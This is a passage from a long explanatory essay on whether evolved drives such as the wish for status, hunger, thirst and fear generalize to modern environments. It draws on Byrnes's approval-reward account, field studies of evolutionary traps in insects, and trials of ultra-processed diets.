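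Byrnes uses the example of spiders again to explain how the drive for approval extends beyond face-to-face contact. If genes could penalize only the sight of a spider, people would soon learn to end the unpleasantness by shutting their eyes. He argues that this doesn't happen because learned predictions feed into the reward signal, so a thought close enough in meaning to the sight of a spider also triggers a real penalty. In the same way, someone who realizes an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward then, even if they are alone. Praise from a stranger on a forum is close enough in meaning to an approving face to have the same effect, so Byrnes's account also fits the forums that Tyre found so telling. Even imagined approval brings a faint reward. Byrnes calls the resulting feeling pride and wouldn't be surprised if some people gave it to themselves 10,000 times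 a day.

The method would not work for fitness. It relies on the overlap between the ideas "I am happy" and "you are happy", and on frequent moments when the signal can be roughly right. For the number of one's descendants, there is no similar overlap between ideas and there are no such frequent moments.

Byrnes's proposal also avoids Turner's obstacle. The genes supply detectors that mark certain moments, and the brain learns which concepts go with those moments, so the genes don't have to locate a concept. This is close to the suggestion that genes identify concepts by examples, except that the examples come from the person's own life.

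Byrnes regards the detectors and the learned predictions as solid but calls the social circuit much more speculative, and as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would register friend or enemy. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* offers some support for the part about learning. It proposes that people can come to associate reward directly with another person's happiness, not only with visible signs of it such as smiles, and reports four online experiments that tested this with monetary rewards on 1,500 American adults. If reward can attach to an inferred state of mind, people can come to want approval without an inborn concept of it. The experiments don't bear on whether Byrnes has the right inborn circuit.

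### Whether the drive is really for status

People might pursue status without any inborn motive for it, because it is useful for almost everything else. Someone who usually gets their way in a group can choose the food when hungry and the topic when curious. Planning a career around prestige would then be no more evidence of an evolved goal than planning one around money.

Byrnes's *Social status part 2/2* compares seeking status to avoiding cliff edges, which people do partly because they understand what a fall would do and partly because of an inborn fear. People avoid playing with loaded guns from understanding alone, and avoid large harmless spiders from inborn fear alone. Byrnes thinks people have inborn drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared, both of which tend to bring influence, but no inborn drive to lead others. He argues that if status were merely useful, nearly everyone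 should have learned to want it, yet people who grew up in the same culture differ widely in how much they care about it. That is suggestive, but the variation could also come from differences in people's other aims and in how well seeking status has worked for them.

Tyre also raised a more damaging suspicion, that "status" is just a name for whatever people turn out to pursue. If a man spends the evening with friends, we can say he is improving his standing among them, and if he stays late at work, we can say he is after a promotion. The idea still rules out the many things he could do that would impress nobody, but it predicts less than it seems to. One commenter on Tyre's post suggested that people look at what human genes make humans do and then form the concept of human status to describe it. The commenter felt no new urge to be groomed after learning that grooming marks status among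 some primates. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because being groomed would not have raised the commenter's standing among humans.

Whether the drive for status generalizes to video games depends on how its target is defined. Some people put enormous effort into raising a character's level, with little benefit outside the game. If the target is the regard and deference of one's group, the drive still works when players admire one another's rank, because that regard is real even if outsiders think little of the rank. It misfires when a player takes pride in outranking computer-controlled characters.

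Some of the drive's success in modern life may come from institutions that have adapted to it. Schools, armies and companies hand out ranks and titles because people work hard for them, and culture changes faster than genes do. If institutions have adapted in this way, the drive's success is weaker evidence of how it would do in a world that nobody had arranged to suit it.

### How people measure status and how they pursue it

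A person who wants status also needs a way to tell how much they have. Hanson proposes that people judge their rank by their absolute wealth, but only their rank in the community at large. He says they have many better clues to their rank among associates. Members of a forager band all knew each other, so people may have needed this shortcut only once they lived in farming communities of around 1,000. Hanson thinks that if people had used relative wealth instead, which would have worked as well at the time, most of the changes he attributes to people misjudging their rank would have been weaker or absent. If he is right, whether a drive for the same abstract goal generalized to modern conditions could have depended on which measure of wealth people used, even though the choice made no difference to their ancestors.

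Abstract drives do have one clear advantage, which is that they can motivate people to do things their ancestors never did. This came up in an exchange between Kaj Sotala, who writes on psychology and AI, and a critic who placed drives on a spectrum. At one end is blinking, where the goal can hardly be told apart from the behavior. At the other are curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which leave people to work out almost everything about what to do. No ancestor ever eradicated a disease, but once people understood how smallpox spread, very old motives were enough to make them eradicate it.

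Sotala agreed that old motives can produce entirely new behavior but thought the motives stay recognizable. Ancient listeners would have understood a story about sorcerers who destroy a disease, and modern readers can understand what drives Homer's heroes. He distinguished deep values, which hardly change, from the strategies people learn for satisfying them, which include much of their taste and sense of identity. A tribal warrior might despise office life but accept it after learning that it offers other ways to earn respect.

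A drive that leaves the choice of action to reasoning is flexible about means, but people can reason just as cleverly about how to get something concrete, such as cake. Long-term planning, the most striking part of Tyre's evidence, therefore does little to show whether the goal is abstract.

### Telling an abstract goal from a simple reward

People rely on learned markers of status, plan for decades to gain it, and pursue it on forums where no one sees anyone's face. We would expect this behavior if people want standing itself, but also if they have a simple reward for approval combined with a great deal of learning. The two explanations predict different behavior only when people can gain approval without standing, or standing without approval.

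| Situation | If people want standing itself | If felt approval is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| They learn that some praise was insincere | It stops pleasing them at once | It goes on pleasing them for a while |
| They could find out what others really think | Worth knowing, even if it is bad | Worth avoiding if it may be bad |
| They could surround themselves with flatterers | Little attraction | Strong attraction |
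| Their standing rises, but they never see or imagine any approval | They keep pursuing it | They lose interest |

Everyday observation suggests that people's social drives follow the reward rather than the abstract goal. *Social drives 2* cites powerful people who collect flunkies, and people who drift away from friends who disapprove of their interests. It also describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game and beams with joy, even though the adult says before and after that he doesn't care. Byrnes's explanation is that the boy's reward depends on what he assumes the adult must feel, so the adult's actual opinion has little effect.

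These are anecdotes, and some of them can be explained in other ways. Flatterers are partly sincere in their deference. People also put off medical tests even though they want to be healthy, so avoiding bad news about their reputation doesn't show that they want only the pleasant feeling.

Insincere praise would be the best test, because an experimenter can change what someone believes about the praise without changing the praise itself. The experimenter would then measure how much the person's wish for more praise falls, both immediately and some weeks later. Byrnes's account predicts a lag, because he expects social reactions to outlast beliefs, just as a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. An immediate and complete loss of interest would be better evidence for Tyre's view than long careers are.

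Byrnes wonders whether it is well defined to ask if Approval Reward produces exactly a desire for status, because people use the word "status" loosely. But his account suggests why the drive for status should have held up better than the drive for sweetness. A factory can make food sweet without making it nourishing, whereas approval usually comes from people who do think well of someone, so the cue is almost part of the target. This explanation doesn't depend on the target being abstract. It also implies that the drive should misfire wherever approval is easy to produce without real regard, and Byrnes suggests that people may one day get addicted to flattering digital friends.

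## Field studies of animals in altered environments

Humans have perhaps a dozen drives worth comparing, which is too few to tell which feature of a drive made it fail. Other species offer many more cases, because people have changed those species' environments within a few generations. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein screened 594 papers and kept 43 that clearly demonstrated such failures, covering 100 species.

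The failures counted in these field studies are *evolutionary traps*, in which rapid change leads animals to prefer an option that lowers their survival or reproduction. To demonstrate a trap, researchers must show that animals choose the option at least as readily as the alternatives, and that those choosing it die sooner or leave fewer young. Ecologists call it an *ecological trap* when the option is a place to live or breed. In an evolutionary trap, the animal's drive nearly always misfires too, because following it no longer secures the mate, meal or safe nest it used to.

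### Beetles on beer bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Dongara, Western Australia. Males of this species fly a meter or two above the ground looking for females, which are larger and can't fly. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, three of the four bottles at the site had attracted males.

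Gwynne and Rentz then set out four bottles on open ground. Beetles came to two of them within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until someone removed him. Another male held on while ants bit his genitals. According to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the open end, so beer did not attract them.

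Robertson and Blumstein explain that male beetles judge a mate by her size, red-brown color and bumpy surface. The bottles were brown, had small bumps around the base and were far bigger than any beetle. They were a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that provokes a stronger response than the cue itself. The biologist Niko Tinbergen developed the idea in work on birds. An oystercatcher will ignore its own egg when offered a much larger one.

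If larger females lay more eggs, a male that prefers larger mates without limit does as well as one whose preference stops at the size of the largest real female, as long as there are no bottles on the ground. Selection therefore could not rule out the unlimited preference, just as it could not favor one of Hanson's two ways of recognizing water over the other.

Robertson and Blumstein report that the males went back to mating with females after the manufacturer removed the bumps from the bottles. This is fairly good evidence that the bumps helped attract them. However, the original test was very small, and a count of beetles on bottles can't show how many matings the population lost.

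### Mayflies on asphalt

Sunlight vibrates in every direction across its path, but light reflected from a smooth water surface is horizontally polarized, meaning it vibrates mostly horizontally. For most of the history of life on land, water was the main source of horizontally polarized light, so water insects came to rely on it to find ponds.

Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, found that mayflies lay eggs on dry asphalt because it reflects light polarized much as water does. Eggs laid on a road all dry out and die. Asphalt can also be a supernormal stimulus, since natural water polarizes roughly 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, while dark, smooth artificial surfaces commonly polarize 95% or more.

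*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports observations of mayflies at a bridge over the Danube in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Females fly upstream along the river, and the bridge interrupted the band of polarized light they were following. They gathered around the bridge's lamps and laid huge numbers of eggs on the roadway instead of in the water below. An earlier observer had recorded 1.5 million mayflies on a lit road surface in one night. The remedy Robertson and Blumstein list is to put lamps at the foot of the bridge, which keeps the insects near the river, where their eggs survive.

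*Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes a field experiment that helps to separate two possible reasons asphalt attracts mayflies: its darkness and the polarization of the light it reflects. The researchers offered mayflies smooth black plastic and a matte black surface molded from rose petals, which polarizes light only weakly. Mayflies landed on the plastic more than on any other surface and hardly ever on the matte one. Many landed on the petal texture when it was covered with glass, which polarizes light more strongly.

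### What predicts a trap

Many animals live among roads and rubbish unharmed, so a theory of evolutionary traps also has to explain why some animals avoid them. Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, proposed that a new object is more likely to trap animals the more it resembles a cue they used to rely on, especially if that cue was reliable. They also expected animals to be slow to reject a cue if ignoring it used to be disastrous. Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, illustrates this reasoning with a Cuban tree frog that swallowed a Christmas light in a Florida garden. Until recently, a small glow on a tree was always an insect, and a frog that ignored it could go hungry. The frog that swallowed the light eventually spat it out and was unharmed.

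According to Zimmer, the 2013 paper surveyed 445 studies and found that 86% of severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers call a trap severe when animals prefer it to a better option, which nearly requires some extra attraction. A trap can also form when the cue stays the same and only the outcome gets worse. For example, people planted trees in the habitat of an endangered desert lizard, which gave its predators perches, and the lizards still preferred the area after it had become deadly.

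A new thing's resemblance to an old cue can help or harm an animal. Australian bush rats defend themselves more strongly against an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they know, even if they have never survived an attack by it. But *Comparative cognition for conservationists* notes that plastic waste often has the color, shape and motion of prey, so turtles and seabirds eat it. Some plastic in the ocean also gives off dimethyl sulfide, a chemical that seabirds use to find food. Whether the animal's response helps depends on whether the new thing shares the danger or food value of the old one, which can't be determined from information about the animal alone.

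Variety in the ancestral environment is the third predictor, after resemblance and how harmful mistakes were in the past. Under the multiple-predator hypothesis, prey that evolved among many kinds of predators are more likely to flee correctly from a new kind. Animals from islands without predators often ignore the signs of one, because carrying on was always their ancestors' best response. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* also predicts the opposite error, in which animals neglect a new resource that would benefit them. Studies of evolutionary traps tend to miss this error because an animal that leaves good food alone attracts less notice than one trying to mate with a bottle.

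### Seven families of flies

Most trap studies describe a single species after something has gone wrong. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, instead exposed many kinds of water-breeding flies to the same range of cues. They worked on lawns beside five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State, visiting each site three times in May and June 2012. At each site they laid out rows of oil-filled trays 5, 10 and 50 meters from the river. Every row had five trays, painted from white to black:

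| Tray | Reflected light that is polarized | Natural equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16% | Land |
| Light gray | 28% | Water |
| Medium gray | 51% | Water |
| Dark gray | 87% | None |
| Black | 99% | None |

Each session lasted two hours and ended half an hour after sunset. The researchers moved the trays within their rows every 20 minutes so that position would not favor any shade. They caught 6,720 flies from 12 families, seven of which were common enough to analyze.

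All seven families came in the greatest numbers to the two darkest trays, which polarized light more strongly than anything in nature. Distance from the river changed the strength of the preference in several families, but not in a consistent direction. Two families, the biting midges and the long-legged flies, seemed to avoid the strongest polarization at 10 meters, and nobody has explained why. Robertson and colleagues infer that the families choose habitat by similar rules, under which stronger polarization indicates better water.

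Shade and polarization varied together in the trays, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, though the matte black surface in the mayfly experiment makes darkness an unlikely explanation. The experiment also can't show which features separate trapped species from untrapped ones, because that would require some species that escape, and every family here responded in much the same way. The seven families are related and may have inherited the response from a common ancestor, so they don't count as independent tests.

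The result shows that relying on one fixed cue can lead a whole group of animals to make the same mistake. Polarized light was such a reliable sign of water that ancestral insects had little to gain from checking other cues.

### When experience can correct a drive

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that animals often keep making a mistake after the first few times, even though almost all of them can learn. It divides learning into four steps, any of which can fail: perceiving a cue, responding to it, experiencing an outcome and adjusting.

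| What the animal needs | A case where it is missing |
|---|---|
| To perceive the new cue | Minnows in murky water can't see a new predator well enough to learn about it |
| To survive and face the choice again | Some insects choose a place for their eggs only once |
| To be there for the outcome | Frogs leave the pond after laying eggs |
| To connect the outcome with the choice | House finches feed beside sick birds and fall ill later |
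| To find the outcome unpleasant | Gannets get easy meals behind fishing boats |

The frogs may be able to learn where water lasts. But if a warmer climate dries their pond early and thousands of tadpoles die, the mother has already left unharmed, so she has no reason to look for a deeper pool the next year. An outcome can also come too fast for an animal to learn from it. A bear on a railway line may have no time to react between noticing a train and being hit, so the review mentions warning signals that bears could learn to respond to.

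Gannets are a more troubling case for the idea that learning will rescue a drive, because learning is what traps them. Fishing boats throw unwanted fish overboard, and a gannet soon learns to follow the boats because it gets food for little flying. But this food is poorer than the gannet's usual prey and unsuitable for its chicks. To escape, the bird would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time. In the terms of the berry example, its experience is quite reliable about how easily it can fill its own stomach but gives it almost no information about its chicks.

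Inborn avoidance can block learning. An animal that never tries red berries, for example, can't learn whether they are good to eat. Repetition can make avoidance worse, since an animal that startles at a loud noise may react more strongly each time, even if the noise signals food. Young salmon memorize the smell of their home stream, and pollution can later interfere with their ability to follow it. They would then have to switch to another sense, which is harder, according to the review, than learning that a familiar cue has changed its meaning.

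Animals sometimes learn to avoid a harmful food. The northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial, eats toads, and a large cane toad carries enough poison to kill it. A quoll that eats a small toad and only becomes ill avoids large ones too. The quoll can learn from the experience because the illness comes soon after the meal and doesn't kill it.

The review concludes that learning ability alone can be a poor predictor of which animals adjust. People learn more flexibly than any other species, yet manufactured food still traps them. The evidence is a set of well-chosen cases, not a statistical comparison of species, so it doesn't show that learning ability is irrelevant. But the frog and gannet cases are enough to refute the idea that a capable learner will escape a trap regardless of its experience.

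### From wildlife to people

The insect evidence is strongest for drives that depend on one cue, and many human drives depend on several. Even among insects, a second cue protects an animal only if the animal gives it enough weight to override the first. Dragonflies can assess other qualities of water besides polarization, yet *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators* describes pairs laying eggs on the hood of a parked car. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* reports that the relative weight of the cues is still unclear.

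People may also be able to recognize when an instinct is misleading them. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* argues that our large brains let us override such instincts, which Tinbergen's birds could not do. A mayfly likewise cannot learn that polarized light is misleading it and fly on to the river. But a person who resists cake every afternoon still wants it, because overriding a drive does not change the drive.

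The animal cases are a biased sample because researchers look for traps where something has gone wrong. Robertson and colleagues note that all of the more than 50 known ecological traps were discovered only after people had accidentally created them. About half of the species in Robertson and Blumstein's sample are threatened, which could mean that traps endanger species or just that biologists watch rare species more closely. Traits that kept working in new conditions, which Egeland calls mismatch resistant, rarely appear in such samples. Researchers can therefore use these cases to study how a drive fails, but not to estimate the share of drives that fail.

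Social influence is the largest gap. Barrett, Zepeda and colleagues (2019), in *Counter-Culture*, reviewed whether animals that learn from one another cope better with rapid change, and found that copying can either spread a solution or preserve an outdated habit. Their model divides a population into a share p that copies the previous generation and a share 1 − p that tries to innovate, succeeding with probability s. Once a change has made all the old behavior useless, the share Q of animals behaving well follows

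Q(now) = (1 − p)s + p × Q(one generation ago).

If half of all attempts to innovate succeed, and a constant 90% of animals copy while the rest innovate, only 5% behave in ways that suit the new conditions in the first generation after the change, 9.5% in the second and 13.6% in the third. If 50% copy, the figures are 25%, 37.5% and 43.8%. Barrett and colleagues call this delay the "inertia of tradition". Nautilus' *How Climate Change Makes Social Learning Among Animals More Important* describes whales that refused fish for 75 days, until one starved to death.

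The model covers copying but not social reinforcement. Even for copying, Barrett and colleagues had to take many of their examples from laboratory studies, because social learning is hard to study in the wild.

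## Laboratory experiments on hunger, thirst and fear

An animal in the field encounters all of a new object's features at once, so biologists often can't tell which one misled it. Experimenters can change one feature at a time, and they have done so for hunger, thirst and fear. All three drives are old and strong, but hunger often fails to generalize to modern conditions, thirst seldom fails, and fear generalizes to some modern dangers much better than to others.

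### Overeating on a hospital ward

For *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (2019), Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues had ten men and ten women live on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food (industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives) and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers served each person twice the energy they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two menus contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, salt and fiber.

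People ate an average of 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg during two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg during two weeks on the other. Part of the change was probably water, because they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, but body fat rose by 0.4 kg on that diet and fell by 0.3 kg on the other.

Sweetness does not explain this result. People ate about 93 grams of sugar a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed one, so the extra energy came from fat and from carbohydrates other than sugar. They also did not report being hungrier on the ultra-processed diet. A supernormal stimulus, like the beer bottles that attracted jewel beetles, should be more attractive than the natural one, but participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as more pleasant than the unprocessed ones.

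Participants ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, which fits the hypothesis, discussed by Bourrat and Griffiths, that people eat until they reach a fixed amount of protein. Protein supplied 15.6% of the energy on the unprocessed menu and 14% on the ultra-processed one. Someone aiming for a fixed amount would need to eat 1.11 times as much (15.6/14) on the ultra-processed menu, or roughly 280 extra kcal for a person who eats 2,500. Hall and colleagues calculated that protein could explain at most about half of the overeating.

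A later trial suggests that the real share is smaller. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* (2025) gave 21 young adults two ultra-processed diets, one with 13% of its energy from protein and the other with 30%. People who ate only until they had enough protein would have cut their intake by more than half on the higher-protein diet. The participants cut theirs by 196 kcal a day and still took in more energy than they used. Each diet lasted only 54 hours, but a strong appetite for protein should have been apparent by then.

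### Which feature of the food matters

The two menus in the 2019 trial differed in more than processing. The ultra-processed meals contained little natural fiber, so the kitchen dissolved fiber supplements in the drinks. With the drinks included, the two menus had equal energy density (kcal per gram), but without them the ultra-processed food was about 85% more energy-dense. Participants also ate the ultra-processed meals faster.

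Hall's team then ran a second trial, which tested four diets for one week each, to separate some of these features. The diets varied in energy density and in their share of "hyperpalatable" foods, which researchers define by combinations of nutrients, such as fat with sugar or carbohydrate with salt, rather than by how much people like them. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) gives the composition of the meals, and Hall described the results for the first half of the participants in an interview with Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action*.

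| Energy from ultra-processed food | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) | Energy from hyperpalatable food | Intake compared with the first diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| 88% | 1.95 | 74% | About 1,000 kcal a day more |
| 80% | 1.90 | 56% | More, though perhaps by less |
| 81% | 1.01 | 55% | No overeating |

The trial has since finished. In *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, an interview for IFT's food technologists' magazine, Hall confirmed the contrast between the second and fourth diets. People can evidently eat a diet that is four-fifths ultra-processed without overeating if it isn't energy-dense and has fewer hyperpalatable foods. No diet combined low energy density with many hyperpalatable foods, so we can't tell from the trial what those foods do by themselves.

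The trials had different results on eating speed. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster in 2019, but in the second trial they ate all four diets at about the same rate while their intake differed by hundreds of kcal a day. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. They found that speed affected energy intake throughout. These results are compatible if speed and energy density each cause overeating, but they rule out speed as the whole explanation for the 2019 result.

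A British trial looks like a sharper contradiction. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) reports that 55 adults with overweight or obesity ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, with both diets following official advice on healthy eating. They lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. The researchers supplied about 4,000 kcal a day, according to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2025), so the participants weren't short of food. *Bing Crosby Science*, a critical post on the blog Uncertainty Principles, argues that losing weight on an ultra-processed diet refutes the claim that such food makes people fat. It adds that the difference between the diets was not statistically significant among the people who completed the trial.

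The critic is right that processing itself doesn't make people gain weight, and Hall's second trial also suggests this. But before the trial the British participants had been eating their usual diets, which were probably worse than either trial diet, and some may have volunteered because they wanted to lose weight. The 2019 finding that people eat more of one menu than of another still holds despite this objection.

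*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports no overall effect of an ultra-processed diet on how much people ate at a single meal afterwards. Its 27 participants, aged 18 to 25, ate fixed amounts of food for two weeks, with either 81% or none of the energy from ultra-processed products, and then chose freely from a buffet containing both kinds. Participants aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed weeks, but this came from an exploratory analysis of part of a small sample. The trial therefore gives little sign that two weeks of such food changes a person's appetite afterwards. Because portions were fixed, it does not show how much people would eat during the diet if they could choose.

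### Whether people choose food for its nutrients

The 2019 trial can also be read as a success for appetite, because people offered unprocessed food stopped eating sooner. To find out why, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, including Hall, reanalyzed the trial's 1,680 meals, excluding snacks and drinks, in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2026).

On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight but took in 330 fewer kcal a day. Just over half of what they ate by weight was food with less than 1 kcal per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables. They left a lot of pasta, steak and cream on their plates, and some ate over 500 grams of a vegetable such as spinach or broccoli in one meal.

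Brunstrom and colleagues think people were balancing energy against vitamins and minerals. In the unprocessed meals, the main sources of vitamin A were carrots and spinach, so people had to fill up on bulky food to get enough. In the ultra-processed meals, the main sources were French toast sticks and pancakes. Manufacturers add vitamins to many energy-rich products, so people who eat these products no longer have to choose between vitamins and energy.

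The other part of their explanation concerns fat and carbohydrate. People tended to combine foods so that each supplied about half of the energy, and they ate more at meals with an even blend. If x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from the two, the evenness of the blend is

1 − |2x − 1|,

which is 1 for an equal split and 0 for pure fat or pure carbohydrate. Ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.82 and unprocessed ones 0.74. A croissant arrives already blended, whereas someone eating potatoes and steak has to do the blending on the plate.

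A statistical model using the blend and the share of energy from low-density foods reproduced 88% of the difference in intake between the diets. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the model was fitted to the same meals, and a meal that gets much of its energy from low-density foods such as spinach will almost necessarily contain few calories.

A more serious problem with calling this "nutritional intelligence", as Brunstrom and colleagues do, is that people's choices didn't lower the energy density of the unprocessed meals overall. The food in those meals, excluding drinks, averaged 1.06 kcal per gram as served, according to Hall and colleagues, and 1.08 as eaten. Brunstrom and colleagues treat this low density as a result of what people chose, but the meals were already that low when served. People could have raised the density by eating only the pasta and steak. That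 they didn't is evidence against a simple preference for dense food, though weaker evidence than a preference for vegetables would be. They also ate 99% of the blueberries and only 25% of the side salad, as we would expect if they preferred sweet food.

By the same figures, people made up for roughly four-fifths of the ultra-processed food's higher energy density by eating less of it. The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 kcal. The same weight of ultra-processed food, at 1.96 kcal per gram, would have contained about 1,300 kcal, but people ate only 424 grams, or 830 kcal. The remaining difference was still enough to make them gain weight.

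Choices between photographs of food also provide evidence for nutritional intelligence. Brunstrom and Schatzker (2022), in *Micronutrients and food choice*, asked 45 adults to choose repeatedly between pairs of fruits and vegetables. The adults tended to prefer pairs whose vitamins and minerals complemented each other, even after the analysis controlled for energy density and a liking for variety. In a second experiment, 83 adults showed the same tendency after the analysis controlled for their knowledge of nutrition. The tendency was slight, and each experiment used only a few foods.

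If people do choose food for its nutrients, they need some way of knowing what it contains. The most obvious way is *flavor-nutrient learning*, in which someone comes to associate a flavor with the food's effects after swallowing. Researchers have demonstrated this in other animals, but *Flavour-nutrient learning in humans* (Yeomans, 2012) reviews many human experiments that failed to find it. Yeomans blames details of design, such as flavors that were already familiar or participants who weren't hungry. That may be right, but an effect that appears only under such particular conditions is a doubtful explanation for everyday food choices.

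Stronger learning would not necessarily help either. Yeomans distinguishes learning to like a flavor because nutrients follow it from learning how filling a food is. Learning how filling an energy-dense food is would help people eat less of it, but learning to like its flavor would make them want it more, much as the gannets learned to follow fishing boats.

*Human nutritional intelligence underestimated* (2023), which grew out of a lecture by Brunstrom, suggests that this learning is social. Cooks learn from their cuisine which foods go together and how much of them makes a meal, so they can serve a balanced dinner without knowing anything about vitamins. If so, social learning would stop protecting people when products change faster than customs, because their recipes and habits might no longer fit what they eat. That implication makes the idea worth testing. So far, the evidence for it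 is as modest as the evidence for the rest of the case.

### Why thirst has held up

People who have clean water nearly always drink enough, whether they live in a desert camp or an air-conditioned office. This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that attributes misfires to the senses, because thirst has a concrete target (enough water in the body), doesn't have to be learned, and can't be reasoned away.

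When the body loses water, the salts in the blood become more concentrated. A few small brain regions lie outside the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood away from brain tissue. As the concentration rises, some nerve cells in these regions lose water and shrink slightly, which makes them fire. A rise of one or two percent is enough to make a person thirsty. A loss of blood volume also triggers thirst, through a hormone. Oka, Ye and Zuker showed in 2015 that switching on such nerve cells with light makes mice drink at once, even if they have just had all the water they want.

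Thirst also relies on outside cues. Water takes ten minutes or more to change the blood much, but drinking quenches thirst within about a minute. Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from thirst cells in mice and found that the cells quieted as soon as the mice began to drink, long before the water could have reached the cells. When the mice drank salty water, the cells quieted at first but became active again within minutes, as sensors in the gut detected the salt and corrected the early estimate from the mouth.

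Zocchi, Wennemuth and Oka (2017) nearly carried out Hanson's thought experiment about a liquid with only some of the signs of water. They engineered mice so that blue light activated the taste cells that normally respond to water. Thirsty mice licked eagerly at a dry spout that gave off the light. So the cue can fool an animal, but the effect doesn't last as it does with food, because a mouse that has licked only light is still thirsty.

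The tongue detects sweetness whether or not the body needs more energy, so that need does little or nothing to check the desire for sweet food. Sweetness receptors and thirst cells are both fixed and hard to override by reasoning, so a tie to perception doesn't distinguish the two drives. They differ in what their sensors measure, since thirst cells measure something very close to the drive's target.

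An internal sensor fails as an external one does if it measures a correlate of what the body needs and the correlation breaks. The urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide in the blood, although the body's more urgent need is usually for oxygen. As long as animals breathed ordinary air, carbon dioxide built up when oxygen ran short. A worker in a tank filled with nitrogen still breathes out carbon dioxide, so he feels no shortage of air and may pass out without warning. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive can black out for a related reason. Fear of heights, by contrast, relies on an external cue that still works.

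Hunger complicates the contrast because it also has internal sensors. The stomach registers stretching, the gut registers nutrients, and body fat releases the hormone leptin, which signals to the brain roughly how much energy is stored. A fall in leptin makes people very hungry, but a rise does little to stop them eating. This asymmetry made sense when starvation was the greater danger. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (2026) notes that people compensate poorly when experimenters secretly change the energy density of their meals, so internal sensors evidently do not correct food intake as quickly as water intake.

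Thirst also has an advantage over hunger apart from its sensors, because healthy kidneys get rid of surplus water within hours, while the body stores surplus energy as fat. People can drink more than they need every day without the water harming them. But older people often feel too little thirst when dehydrated, and some marathon runners dilute their blood dangerously by drinking on a schedule instead of when they are thirsty.

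What a sensor measures is therefore a better guide to whether these drives generalized than how tightly it controls behavior. But there are few cases, and the distinction was proposed after their outcomes were known. A fairer test would take drives whose sensors are well understood and predict which new conditions will make them fail. For example, anyone who knew that the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide could have predicted that nitrogen would suffocate people without warning.

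### Fear of snakes, guns and cars

Dangers vary from place to place, so learning what to fear during one's lifetime should be useful. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that some human fears come from prepared learning. On this view, people learn to fear snakes and spiders after very little experience, and these fears are hard to lose.

In experiments published in 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys videos of other monkeys that seemed terrified of various objects. The viewers became afraid of toy snakes and a toy crocodile but not of flowers or a toy rabbit. They had never encountered a snake, so they could not have learned the difference from experience.

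In the usual experiment with people, the experimenter pairs a picture with mild electric shocks until the picture makes the person's palms sweat, then stops the shocks and keeps showing the picture. If evolution prepared people to fear snakes, the sweating should persist longer for snakes than for flowers. Hugdahl and Kärker (1981) compared snakes and spiders with a modern danger, electrical outlets, and found that responses to the snakes and spiders lasted longer. But when Hugdahl and Johnsen (1989) paired pictures of guns pointed at the viewer with loud noise, the responses lasted about as long as those to snakes.

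In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments, with nearly 1,900 participants, that tested whether conditioned fear responses last longer for pictures of snakes and spiders than for neutral pictures. Only 10 found that they did, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support the idea.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Ten of the 32 results were positive, and chance alone should have produced only one or two if there were no effect. Experiments averaging about 60 people each would often miss a small real effect. Journals prefer positive results, though, and some failures probably never appeared in print. The review does show that the effect in people is neither large nor dependable. It covers only how long sweating persists, so it doesn't overturn the monkey experiments, which tested how the fear begins.

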